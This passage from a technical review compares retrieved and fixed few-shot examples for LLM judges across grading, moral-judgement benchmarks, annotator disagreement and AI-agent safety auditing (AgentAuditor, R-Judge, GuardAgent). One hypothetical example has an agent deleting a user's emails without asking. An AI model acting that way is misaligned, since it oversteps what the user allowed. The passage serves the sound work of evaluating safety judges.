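Results from classification fit this account. *CLL-RetICL* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists copying and misleading by similarity as the two main weaknesses of nearest-neighbour selection. It compares plain nearest neighbours with a balanced method, which retrieves the nearest examples separately for each label, and averages accuracy over three models. Plain nearest neighbours did better at sorting news articles by topic, at 92.9% against 90.6%, but worse at sorting sentences by whether they are grammatical, at 72.4% against 80.8%.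 (The paper's tables give two different scores for one model, and the lower one would make the balanced method's second average 77.5%.) One misplaced word can make a sentence ungrammatical without changing its topic, much as one word changes the verdict on reading a partner's messages.

However, balancing examples across categories does not always help. Mishra and colleagues also retrieved examples separately for each category, and this usually did worse than taking the nearest examples overall. Their categories, though, include welfare and the environment, which are closer to topics than to verdicts.

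### Comparing a judge with its neighbours' vote

A developer can check for copying by leaving out the judge and taking a majority vote of the retrieved labels. If the neighbours of case *x* have labels *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, the vote is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{vote}}(x) = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if a neighbour has label *y* and 0 if it does not. In Dana's case, the two nearest neighbours were the resignation (respects, 0.88) and the pregnancy (breaches, 0.81). That is a tie, and the usual tie-break by similarity gives "respects", which is wrong. With a third neighbour, the illness, the vote is two to one for "breaches". The result can therefore depend on *k*, and a fair comparison gives the vote and the judge the same neighbours.

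Mishra and colleagues compared language models with a vote of the retrieved examples' labels on their political texts. For the Pakistani reports, Mistral 7B scored 0.55 with the codebook alone and 0.77 with the codebook and 20 retrieved examples. The vote of those 20 examples scored about 0.76, recovering 93% of the gain. For sentences from party manifestos, it recovered 75%. Across three datasets and two models, the language model beat the vote in five of six comparisons, but only by 0.015 to 0.056. Its lead was largest when the top labels had almost equal support among the neighbours. When the neighbours all agreed, the vote did as well or better.

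A trial of a judge with retrieved examples should therefore report, as a baseline, the accuracy of a simple vote among those examples' labels. If the judge scores well above the vote, it is using more than those labels, as GPT-3 did on film reviews when the vote was no better than chance. If the two score about the same, the judge may just be copying the labels.

The judge and the neighbours' vote can have equal scores without the judge copying the vote, because they may be wrong about different cases. If each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they could agree on every case or on as few as 60% of them. A developer can learn more by counting how often the judge makes the same error when the vote is wrong. They can also flip the neighbours' labels and count how many verdicts change with them.

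### Label balance and order

Neighbours often share a label, so one label can dominate a retrieved prompt even when the pool is balanced. In the datasets of Mishra and colleagues, the most common label made up 53% to 76% of the retrieved examples on average. That share also varies from case to case. In *One size doesn't fit all*, Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2024) argue that cases whose neighbours have conflicting labels need more examples than cases whose neighbours all have the same label. They trained a classifier to choose the number of examples for each case.

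Suppose each of eight neighbours independently has a 90% chance of sharing the new case's label. Then 43% of prompts will contain only one label. If the eight examples are instead drawn at random from a pool split evenly between two labels, fewer than 1% of prompts will contain only one.

Lopsided prompts can cause two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the label that occurs most often among the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to give the label of the last one. Both act roughly like a change in the judge's threshold. As a simplification, let *e*(*x*) be the evidence for "breaches" in the case itself and *b*(*S*) the push from the example set *S*. The judge answers "breaches" when

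$$e(x) + b(S) > 0$$

Retrieval changes *b* from case to case, so two equally good responses can receive different rewards. With a fixed set, the threshold may be wrong, but it is the same for every case. The push from retrieved neighbours usually helps if most of them have the right label, but in a boundary pair it pushes the judge away from the correct verdict.

Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, measured both biases in models that OpenAI has since replaced. The study used 72 essays by learners of English, 24 each that human experts had rated high, medium and low. One of its 118 prompts had no scored examples. The others had one, two or three, in every possible sequence of levels, including repeats, with three different sets of essays for each sequence. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored all 72 essays with each prompt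 on a five-point scale, which gave about 51,000 scores. Yoshida used regression on the three-example prompts to separate the effect of the number of examples at each level from the effect of the last example's level.

The table converts the regression coefficients into points on the five-point scale. The middle column gives the change in an essay's score when the last example is a low-rated essay instead of a high-rated one, with the same number of examples at each level.

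| Model version | Effect of a low last example | Significant effects of the number of examples at each level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | −0.27 | More medium examples raised scores; more low ones lowered them |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | −0.33 | None |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | −0.38 | More low examples raised scores |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | −0.06 | None |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.00 | None |
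| GPT-4, January 2024 | +0.03 | None |

Recency bias was clear in all three versions of GPT-3.5 and small or absent in GPT-4. The evidence for majority-label bias is weaker. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, including more low-scored examples raised the model's scores, the opposite of what the bias predicts.

Putting a low-scoring example last improved the June 2023 version's agreement with the experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, but reduced the November version's. Yoshida suggests that the June version scored too generously and the November version too harshly, so lowering the scores helped only the June version. A developer who tunes the order of examples for a judge model would need to retest it after the model is updated.

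*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports much larger effects in small models. Liu gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight short descriptions of animals, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and asked them to label another. With balanced labels, the models labelled 51% to 86% of the dogs correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on dogs fell to 12% or less. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dogs was 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels. In one test, a single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

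These were mostly base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and their prompts consisted of lines such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", whereas a judge's instructions normally list every permitted label. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the standard chat format reduced the gap between balanced and one-sided prompts to 18 points, and in another instruction-tuned model the pattern reversed. Large judges may be much less sensitive, as GPT-4 was to essay order. A developer can easily test this by running the same cases with the examples in reverse order and counting the verdicts that change.

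## Does retrieval make a judge's labels more accurate?

Retrieval makes some judges more accurate and others less accurate. Three trials have tested retrieved examples on judging tasks. Retrieval did about as well as a fixed set at checking answers, much worse than an optimised fixed set at grading students' work, and much better than random examples at recognising unsafe behaviour by AI agents.

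### Does a judge need examples at all?

On some tasks, a judge does just as well with instructions alone as with examples. Lee and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, chose the same response as human annotators. They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of responses for each of three tasks: picking the better summary, the more helpful reply and the less harmful reply. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the annotators agreed.

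| Examples in the prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmlessness, with detailed instructions and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| One | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| Two | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 | 69.2 |

Examples helped only with harmlessness, where adding two raised agreement by 2.7 points. With this many pairs, each percentage has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 0.8 points, so the gain is probably real. The small declines on the other two tasks could be due to chance. But in a prompt with detailed instructions, eight examples cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

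A poor choice of examples doesn't seem to explain the lack of gain on summaries. Lee and colleagues repeated the one-example test ten times with a different random example each time, and the best result was 76.1%, the same as with no examples. They suggest that the model could already do the task, so that examples were unhelpful or distracting. Annotators agree with one another on only 73% to 77% of summary pairs, which may have left the judge little to gain. (The comparison flatters the judge, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the annotators had been confident.)

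Agreement on harmlessness may have risen because the examples showed the judge how much risk the annotators would accept. But examples no longer helped when the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing (last column of the table), which complicates this explanation. With the same detailed instructions but no written reasoning, two examples still raised agreement from 70.1% to 71.6%.

### Nine judges and 200 answers

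Ragas compared several ways of choosing examples in August 2025, using nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its dataset, EvalsBench, has about 200 cases. Each contains a question, an expert's notes on what a good answer must cover, a model's answer, and a human verdict of pass or fail. In one case, the question is how to value a technology start-up before an investment round. The notes list five points, such as forecasting the company's cash flows and comparing it with similar companies, and the answer passes because it covers all five.

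The table gives F1 scores for each kind of example and for a prompt that a coding agent optimised on labelled cases. The last row gives averages calculated from these scores.

| Judge | No examples | Fixed | Random | Retrieved | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 86.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 93.6 |
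| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 95.8 |
| Average | 84.1 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

Retrieval beat the fixed set with three of the nine judges and scored 1.2 points lower on average. It beat random examples with four judges and was 0.4 points ahead on average. These differences are small for a test of 200 cases. If a judge is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy is

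$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 points, and an F1 score will usually vary by a similar amount.

When two methods are compared on the same cases, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap in accuracy. If there are 20 such cases, the standard error of the gap is again about 2 points. The fixed set's largest lead over retrieval, 4.3 points with o3-mini, is about twice that. If the methods were equally good, there would still be roughly a one in three chance of at least one gap that large across nine comparisons.

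The choice of judge made a much clearer difference. With Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, every kind of example, fixed or retrieved, raised the score by 4 to 9 points compared with using no examples. With two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, every kind lowered it by 5 to 13 points.

The optimised prompt was the best or nearly the best option for seven judges, but it lowered the scores of the same two small models by 33 points. Without the optimised prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku may have passed nearly every answer, whatever examples it had. Its F1 scores were all within about a point of 66.7, which is what a judge that passes everything would get if half the answers in the dataset deserve a pass.

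Ragas concludes that no method works for every model and that teams should tune their approach to their model. The data support this, though the conclusion also suits Ragas's interests as a company that makes evaluation tools. In its summary of the trial, Ragas does not explain how it chose the fixed examples, so they may have been no better than a lucky random draw.

The choice of examples probably mattered so little for two reasons. First, each case in EvalsBench comes with its own grading notes. An answer about valuing start-ups passes or fails according to its own list of points, so another answer on the same subject is little guide to the right verdict. Second, many cases don't depend on the examples at all. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) sorts cases by how often a model labels them correctly across repeated random draws of examples. Most draws produce the correct label in easy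 cases, only certain draws do in brittle cases, and almost none do in a third group.

Suppose that a judge gets 160 of 200 cases right and 10 wrong regardless of which examples it sees. Its labels on the other 30 depend on the examples, and with a typical set it gets half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 87.5%. A method of choosing examples that raised accuracy on those 30 cases from 50% to 70% would raise overall accuracy by only 3 points.

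### Grading students' answers

The strongest result for a fixed set comes from GUIDE, the boundary-focused method in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*. It searches for one set of 4 to 16 examples, which it then uses for every answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote most of the rationales. The search has seven steps:

1. Give every graded answer in the training data a rationale. Experts have written a few of these, and the model writes the rest.
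2. Draw some sets of examples at random and measure the judge's accuracy with each on a separate group of answers, the validation set.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts how well an untested set would do and how uncertain that prediction is.
4. Make new candidate sets, some at random and some by changing the best set so far. One kind of change adds a boundary partner next to an existing example, and another replaces the example with its partner.
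5. Test the most promising candidate on the validation set, update the statistical model, and repeat until the round has used up its 32 tests.
6. Keep the set with the highest accuracy. If several sets tie, prefer one with more boundary pairs.
7. Show the judge model this set while it writes new rationales for all the training answers. Add these to the pool and start again, for five rounds in all.

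In step 4, two examples are boundary partners if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their grades differ by exactly one. In step 5, the most promising candidate is the set $\mathcal{E}$ with the highest expected improvement:

$$EI(\mathcal{E}) = (\mu - g^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - g^+}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the set's predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and *g*⁺ is the best score so far. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. A set can therefore earn a test because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. The score itself rewards accuracy, boundary pairs and a small number of examples.

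The rationales in step 7 are contrastive: the model is given the correct grade and explains why the answer did not get the grade above or below. For an answer that earned 1 out of 2, it explains why the answer deserves more than 0 and what it lacks for a 2. In the earlier example about a pregnant friend, the rationale might say that the assistant never mentions the pregnancy, but that the phrase "happy news" lets the team lead guess it. It might add that giving no reason for the absences would have respected the friend's confidence. Unlike the label alone, such a rationale identifies the detail that decides the label.

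The researchers compared GUIDE with five other ways of choosing examples on three datasets. The first has 314 school students' answers to a physics question, and the judge checks each answer for 11 ideas. The second covers two chemistry tasks, each graded from 0 to 2 on two scales. The third covers four tasks about teachers' understanding of how to teach mathematics, also graded from 0 to 2. The table gives the proportion of exactly correct grades.

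| Examples | Same for every answer? | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | No | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Random set | Yes | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Diverse set | Yes | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Supplied by experts | Yes | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Optimised for accuracy (BRIDGE) | Yes | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Optimised for boundaries (GUIDE) | Yes | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

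The physics dataset has no expert examples, so its expert-supplied result probably comes from the judge with instructions alone. BRIDGE's physics accuracy is calculated from its reported error rate of 0.19. The researchers call the diverse set vote-*k*, but they describe choosing examples that lie far apart rather than using the voting procedure of Su and colleagues.

Retrieval scored slightly higher than the simple fixed sets in physics, but lower than the expert-supplied examples on the other two datasets, by 0.11 and 0.07. These differences are uncertain because the test sets are small, each only a fifth of its dataset. Chemistry has about 35 test answers per scale, or roughly 140 grades in total, so its standard error is about 0.04. In teacher education, the gap shrinks to 0.02 on quadratic weighted kappa, with 0.52 for retrieval and 0.54 for the expert-supplied set.

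The gaps between retrieval and GUIDE, 0.14 in physics, 0.22 in chemistry and 0.19 in teacher education, are much harder to attribute to chance. Most of the wrong grades given with retrieved examples were close to the correct grade. In chemistry, the judge was off by one grade on 40% of answers with retrieval and 20% with GUIDE.

However, GUIDE had advantages other than its fixed set. It tested many candidate sets on the validation answers, while the retriever was never adjusted to fit them. The retriever also took its examples from the initial pool, before GUIDE had improved the rationales. Retrieval from the improved pool might have done better, so the trial doesn't show how much of GUIDE's lead comes from using the same examples every time. BRIDGE also optimises a fixed set but doesn't look for boundaries. It beat retrieval on all three datasets, by 0.03 in physics and by 0.14 or more in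 chemistry and teacher education. Much of the benefit in those last two therefore seems to come from optimisation in general.

The researchers argue that similarity is a poor guide to grades because correct reasoning and a plausible misconception can use the same words. In this trial, all the answers in a pool were also to the same question, so the nearest answer may have been similar only in phrasing.

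*Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that a system using retrieval graded science answers more accurately and consistently than the baselines. But the system retrieves subject knowledge as well as examples with expert rationales, so the examples may account for only part of the gain.

### Judging whether an agent acted safely

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, report a much larger gain from retrieval. Their judge reads records of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and decides whether each agent behaved safely. The system first builds an example pool, which they call a memory:

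1. The judge model reads every record and notes three features: the scenario, such as online shopping; the type of risk; and the agent's behaviour, such as misusing a tool.
2. An encoder turns the whole record and each feature into separate embeddings.
3. An algorithm groups similar records into clusters and picks the record nearest the centre of each. This keeps about a tenth of the dataset.
4. For each of these records, the judge model receives the correct label and writes a rationale for it.

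To judge a new record, the system retrieves examples in two stages. It finds the eight records in the memory whose full text is most similar to the new one, then ranks those eight by their features and puts the top three in the prompt. The ranking score of record *j* is

$$R_j = w_s \cos(s, s_j) + w_r \cos(r, r_j) + w_b \cos(b, b_j)$$

where *s*, *r* and *b* are the embeddings of the new record's scenario, risk and behaviour, and the weights *w* set how much each one counts.

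Suppose an agent deletes a user's old emails without asking. The first stage might find several records about email, including one in which an agent correctly refused to open a suspicious attachment. It might also find a record in which an agent deleted files from shared storage without asking. The second stage can rank the shared storage record higher because the risk and the behaviour match, even though the scenario doesn't. This partly offsets the tendency of embeddings to match on topic.

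Luo and colleagues used R-Judge, an existing set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, to test which parts of the system matter, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge.

| What the judge received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Three nearest examples with rationales (the full system) | 96.1 |
| The same, but without the three features | 94.1 |
| Three nearest examples without rationales | 83.3 |
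| Three random examples with rationales | 82.8 |
| No examples | 81.2 |
| No examples, but asked to reason step by step | 77.8 |
| Three nearest examples with rationales, from a memory built without clustering | 73.6 |
| Every example in the memory, with rationales | 72.0 |

With rationales, retrieved examples raised accuracy by 13.3 points over random ones. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test of about 564 cases, for which the standard error is under 2 points, so chance can't explain the difference. Retrieval mainly reduced false alarms. The share of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts that were wrong fell from about 21% (calculated from its F1 score and recall) to about 4%, while the share of unsafe records it caught rose from 93% to 96%.

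Retrieval and rationales helped much more together than separately. Compared with the judge given no examples, random examples with rationales and retrieved examples without them each added about 2 points, while the full system, which uses both, added 15. Luo and colleagues suggest that when the judge reasons without good examples, it gives too much weight to unlikely risks and labels too many records unsafe. A rationale for a similar case may help it determine which risks matter.

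Two of the results are hard to explain. The judge did worse with the whole memory in its prompt than with no examples, although the memory included the three nearest examples. The prompt's length may be the reason, but in earlier research on long prompts, adding examples usually helped. Retrieval from a memory built without clustering also did worse than no examples, and 9 points worse than random examples from the clustered memory. How the memory was built therefore mattered more than whether examples were retrieved or chosen at random. A developer who adopts nearest-neighbour retrieval without building the memory as carefully can't expect the same gain.

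AgentAuditor also raised other judges' accuracy on R-Judge, but by different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 70.0% to 94.3%, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, rose only from 70.0% to 75.3%.

AgentAuditor could also adapt to different labelling standards. Luo and colleagues labelled the same 1,476 agent records twice, treating ambiguous cases strictly in one version and leniently in the other. Without examples, Gemini's accuracy was 68.0% on the strict labels and 82.6% on the lenient ones. AgentAuditor raised these figures to 91.3% and 91.4%. The examples evidently showed the judge which standard to apply, though a fixed set that included some of the ambiguous cases might have done the same.

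The trial did not test a carefully chosen fixed set of three examples, an important gap for anyone choosing between the two methods. The random examples came from a representative memory, but nobody had selected them to work well together. In the grading trial, GUIDE beat a random fixed set by 12 to 22 points. If optimisation had helped as much on R-Judge, it could have closed most or all of the gap between random and retrieved examples.

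### Near-duplicates in the pool

AgentAuditor's memory came from the same dataset as its test cases. Luo and colleagues report that they excluded the memory cases from scoring, so the judge never saw the correct label of a case it was scored on. But a dataset can contain near-duplicates, such as two records that differ only in a name or a date. If one is in memory and the other is a test case, retrieval will find the one in memory, and the judge may only need to copy its label.

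Such pairs make a retrieval method look better than it would be on new cases. Let *d* be the share of test cases that have a near-duplicate in the pool. The measured accuracy is

$$a = d\,a_{\text{dup}} + (1-d)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

where *a*<sub>dup</sub> is the accuracy on cases with a near-duplicate and *a*<sub>new</sub> the accuracy on the rest. If 30% of cases have one and the judge gets 98% of these right but only 84% of the others, its measured accuracy is 88.2%. A developer whose future cases have no near-duplicates should expect 84%. Random examples gain little from such pairs, because a random draw seldom includes the matching case.

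Near-duplicates are unlikely to account for all of AgentAuditor's gain. Even if the judge was always right when a near-duplicate was available, and otherwise did as well as it did with random examples, about 77% of test cases would need a near-duplicate to raise accuracy from 82.8% to 96.1%. If the judge had been copying the labels of near-duplicates, the three nearest examples should also have helped without rationales, but accuracy was only 83.3%. Near-duplicates could still have contributed, since a rationale written for an almost identical record would apply to the new one almost word for word.

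Near-duplicates with different labels (boundary pairs) can lower a retrieval method's score. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of whether hospital staff may see the data they ask for. The test has 316 cases but only 226 different questions, because many questions come from more than one type of user. A doctor may be allowed to see a patient's diagnosis when an administrator is not. If the pool contained the doctor's request, a retriever would probably return it as the best match for the administrator's request, where its label would be wrong.

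GuardAgent's own trial could not show whether retrieval helps, because every prompt included all the examples in memory. The system is designed to retrieve examples by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. But in the hospital test, the memory held only one hand-written example, so every case got the same one. In a second test, about rules for using websites, the memory held three examples and each prompt included all three. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 98.7% of the hospital cases and 90.0% of the website cases, partly because GuardAgent turns the rules into computer code and runs it. These results can be relevant to the case for using a few good fixed examples.

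Whether near-duplicates are a flaw in a trial depends on how the developer will use the judge. In training, a policy often produces several responses to the same prompt, and they may be very similar. If the pool will contain labelled responses to those prompts, the trial should include them too. But if the judge will later see new prompts, randomly splitting the examples into a pool and test cases will make the results too optimistic.

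A developer can check for this by keeping whole groups of cases out of the pool. *Generative Language Models with RAG for Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2024) uses two collections of student answers, each with a test set containing only questions that don't appear in the training data. One collection also has a test set from subject areas that the training data doesn't cover. In these tests, a retriever can't find another answer to the same question, so any gain must come from examples that carry over to new questions. A simpler check is to group the test cases by their similarity to the nearest example in the pool and report accuracy for each group.

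### Why the trials disagree

The variety of cases may explain much of the difference. In the grading trial, each set of examples served one question or scale, so 16 examples could show most of the ways an answer gains or loses a mark. Agent records vary far more, and those in ASSEBench, the benchmark Luo and colleagues built, cover 29 scenarios and 15 types of risk. Three fixed examples could illustrate only a few of these, while retrieval can provide examples of the relevant type of risk for each record.

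Retrieval did poorly in grading even though the pool held other answers to the same questions, so closeness between the pool and the test cases was not enough by itself. Agent records with similar scenarios, risks and behaviours probably often get the same verdict. But adding these features to AgentAuditor raised its accuracy by only 2 points, so ordinary text similarity was already finding useful examples.

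The rationales also differ between the trials. AgentAuditor's were step-by-step explanations by a Google reasoning model. The sample case that Ragas published has a one-line reason, that the response contains every point in the notes, which would fit any passing answer. But rationales alone don't make retrieval work, since the examples in the grading trial had them too. Most of those came from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, and the initial versions may have been poor guides to the exact boundary between two grades.

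GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in that trial. In Ragas's test, its score fell by 5 points with the fixed set and by 8 with retrieved examples. Two of the three trials therefore include a judge that may be particularly bad at using a changing set of examples. A newer model might do better with retrieval. Even Ragas's test, which had the strongest judges, used only models from 2025 or earlier.

The quality of the fixed set may matter most for a developer's decision, but the trials control it less than any other factor. A reasonable fixed set need not take much work. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* took all the examples for its story judge from about 19 of the 97 rated stories and used the rest to check the judge before relying on it. A retriever would have little to choose from in a pool that small.

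A fairer trial would draw both kinds of example from the same pool, with the same rationales and the same number of examples per prompt. It would use the same validation cases to choose the fixed set and to adjust the retriever. It would also need more test cases than most of these trials had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed is roughly

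$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference in accuracy and *d* is now the share of cases that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If that share is 10%, about 310 cases are enough to detect a difference of 5 points, but a difference of 2 points takes nearly 2,000.

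## Does retrieval help when the judgment is moral or people disagree?

Retrieved examples have raised accuracy on moral cases with clear answers, though the evidence comes from small tests and older models. When people disagree about the label, the better method depends on what the judge has to predict. In one comparison, similar examples usually worked better for predicting a single person's label, while examples that reflected a person's whole range of labels worked better for predicting how a group would divide.

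### Moral cases with clear answers

Two trials of retrieval used ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020). Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuitions. In one pair of everyday scenarios, the narrator paints a room red, using Alex's favourite paint in one and Alex's blood in the other.

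Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left moral dilemmas out of ETHICS. They had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded scenarios with low agreement. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. ETHICS therefore tests whether a model can predict moral judgments that nearly everyone shares, at least among English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

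Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, tested GPT-3 on the short everyday scenarios. Their method, SimPrompting, finds similar examples by shared words instead of embeddings:

1. GPT-3 picks out the most important words in the new scenario.
2. The software counts how often those words occur in each stored case. With *m* occurrences and *N* cases in the pool, the case gets the weight

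$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = 0 \\ \dfrac{100\,N}{64}\,m & \text{if } m > 0 \end{cases}$$

3. The software draws 64 cases at random, favouring those with high weights, and GPT-3 labels the scenario with these examples in its prompt.
4. If GPT-3 is unsure, the software draws again, up to ten times in all, and averages the results.

A case with one matching word has a weight of about 1.6*N*, which is more than the combined weight of all the unrelated cases in the pool, so the random draw strongly favours related cases.

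GPT-3 labelled 92.5% of scenarios correctly with random examples and 94.5% with SimPrompting, about a quarter fewer errors. Human workers scored 93.7%. However, SimPrompting also averages repeated draws and uses 64 examples, where the original ETHICS prompt had 32. Albrecht and colleagues did not measure these effects separately. They noticed that the two methods made very similar errors and that SimPrompting's results varied somewhat less, which is what averaging alone would produce.

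Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, used embeddings to retrieve examples, but only for the justice part of the dataset. Its statements come in groups of four that differ by a few words, with two reasonable and two unreasonable statements in each group. In one group, a parent who rarely nags his son does so today because the boy skipped school (reasonable) or because he cooked chicken instead of beef (unreasonable). A model gets credit for a group only if it judges all four statements correctly.

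| Examples in the prompt | Groups fully correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| 3 random | 70 |
| 3 nearest | 69 |
| 50 random | 77 |
| 50 nearest | 86 |

Retrieval made no real difference with three examples but gained nine groups with 50. The pool contains other groups of four, in which one ending makes a statement reasonable and another makes it unreasonable. Three examples are too few to include a whole group, but the 50 nearest probably included some.

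The gain could still be partly luck. If the two methods differed on only 15 groups, 12 in favour of retrieval and 3 against, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. If they differed on 25, split 17 to 8, it would do so 11% of the time. Scoring by groups also makes the gain look larger than it would be for a judge that labels one case at a time. With its best prompt, GPT-4 labelled 96% of single statements correctly. If errors are independent, 77% of groups corresponds to about 94% of statements, so retrieval raised accuracy on single statements by two or three percentage points.

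Rewording the question made a larger difference than retrieval. On the long Reddit stories, when Rodionov and colleagues asked whether the narrator was an "asshole", the forum's own term, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time, compared with 78% when they asked whether the narrator did the right or the wrong thing. On short stories, it scored 95% when they asked whether the action was acceptable and 78% when they asked about the right thing. They used no examples on these stories or on the other parts of the dataset, where GPT-4 scored 76% on duties and 88% on both virtues and well-being. The tests were small, with 50 or 100 items per part, but it still makes sense for a developer to settle the wording of the question before comparing ways to choose examples.

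### Small rewordings that change the label

Albrecht and colleagues presented SimPrompting's score as a warning. GPT-3 correctly classified visiting elderly relatives in a nursing home while ill with flu as wrong, but its answer changed when the narrator "made sure to spend time" with them despite feeling very unwell. It also classified pouring hot coffee into a cup as acceptable but dumping "burning hot" coffee into it as unacceptable.

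The researchers wrote 30 such rewordings by hand, most of them within minutes, and asked ten people to label each version. Most people kept to the original label, with some exceptions. When the narrator "took" a cat from an animal shelter instead of adopting it, only 20% still found nothing wrong. The rewordings worked equally well whether the prompt used random or similar examples, so retrieval gave no protection. With either method, more than half of GPT-3's errors were on scenarios where no human rater had disagreed with the label.

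These results show that a judge can outscore people on average while its labels still depend on the tone of a sentence. Albrecht and colleagues chose the rewordings to fool the model, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary change of wording alters a label.

Newer models handle the reworded scenarios better. GPT-4 got most of them right, as Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues report in *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, although it failed to recognise that a point one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose is an eye. Newer models may also need examples less. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 91.4% on ETHICS with no examples, and 90.0% with a prompt that combined examples with written reasoning and used about three times as many tokens. Because that prompt added both examples and reasoning, the comparison can't separate their effects, and it is weak evidence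 about how best to choose examples. But it suggests that retrieval can now add only a few points on clear-cut cases.

Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. Albrecht and colleagues looked at why people had disagreed with the ETHICS labels and found that the most common reason, at 44%, was a different but reasonable assumption about the scenario. Annotators in India matched the labels on everyday morality 93.9% of the time, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a sign of some disagreement between cultures. If people disagree even about this dataset, they will disagree much more about the ordinary conversations a judge has to assess.

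### One person's label or a group's

Suppose five reviewers label the advice about Dana's job interviews. Three answer "breaches" and two answer "respects". A judge can try to predict what each reviewer said, or it can try to predict the spread of their labels, here 0.6 to 0.4. Researchers call this spread a soft label. If reviewer *a* gives case *x* the label *yₐ*(*x*), the share of *n* reviewers who choose label *c* is

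$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{a=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_a(x) = c]$$

A judge can predict the spread of reviewers' labels correctly while getting individual reviewers' labels wrong. If the first three of five reviewers answered "breaches" and the judge predicts that the last three did, the spread is correct but four of the five labels are wrong. Individual labels matter to a developer who wants a judge to apply one expert's standard, while the spread matters for knowing how divisive a response would be.

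### Similar examples or representative ones

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, predicted both kinds of label for a competition on learning from disagreement, in which they came second. To predict how an annotator would label a new case, they put ten of that annotator's own past labels in the prompt. They then combined the predictions for all of a case's annotators into a spread. They chose the ten examples in two ways:

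- By similarity. The software repeatedly adds the stored case *x* with the highest value of 0.7 *s*(*q*, *x*) − 0.3 max *s*(*x*, *x*′), where *s* is cosine similarity, *q* is the new case and *x*′ ranges over the examples already chosen. The second term discourages examples that repeat one another.
- By label. The software draws examples at random in the proportions in which the annotator uses each label. If a reviewer answers "breaches" 70% of the time, about seven of the ten examples have that label. The choice depends on the annotator but not on the case, so these examples work much like a fixed set for each person.

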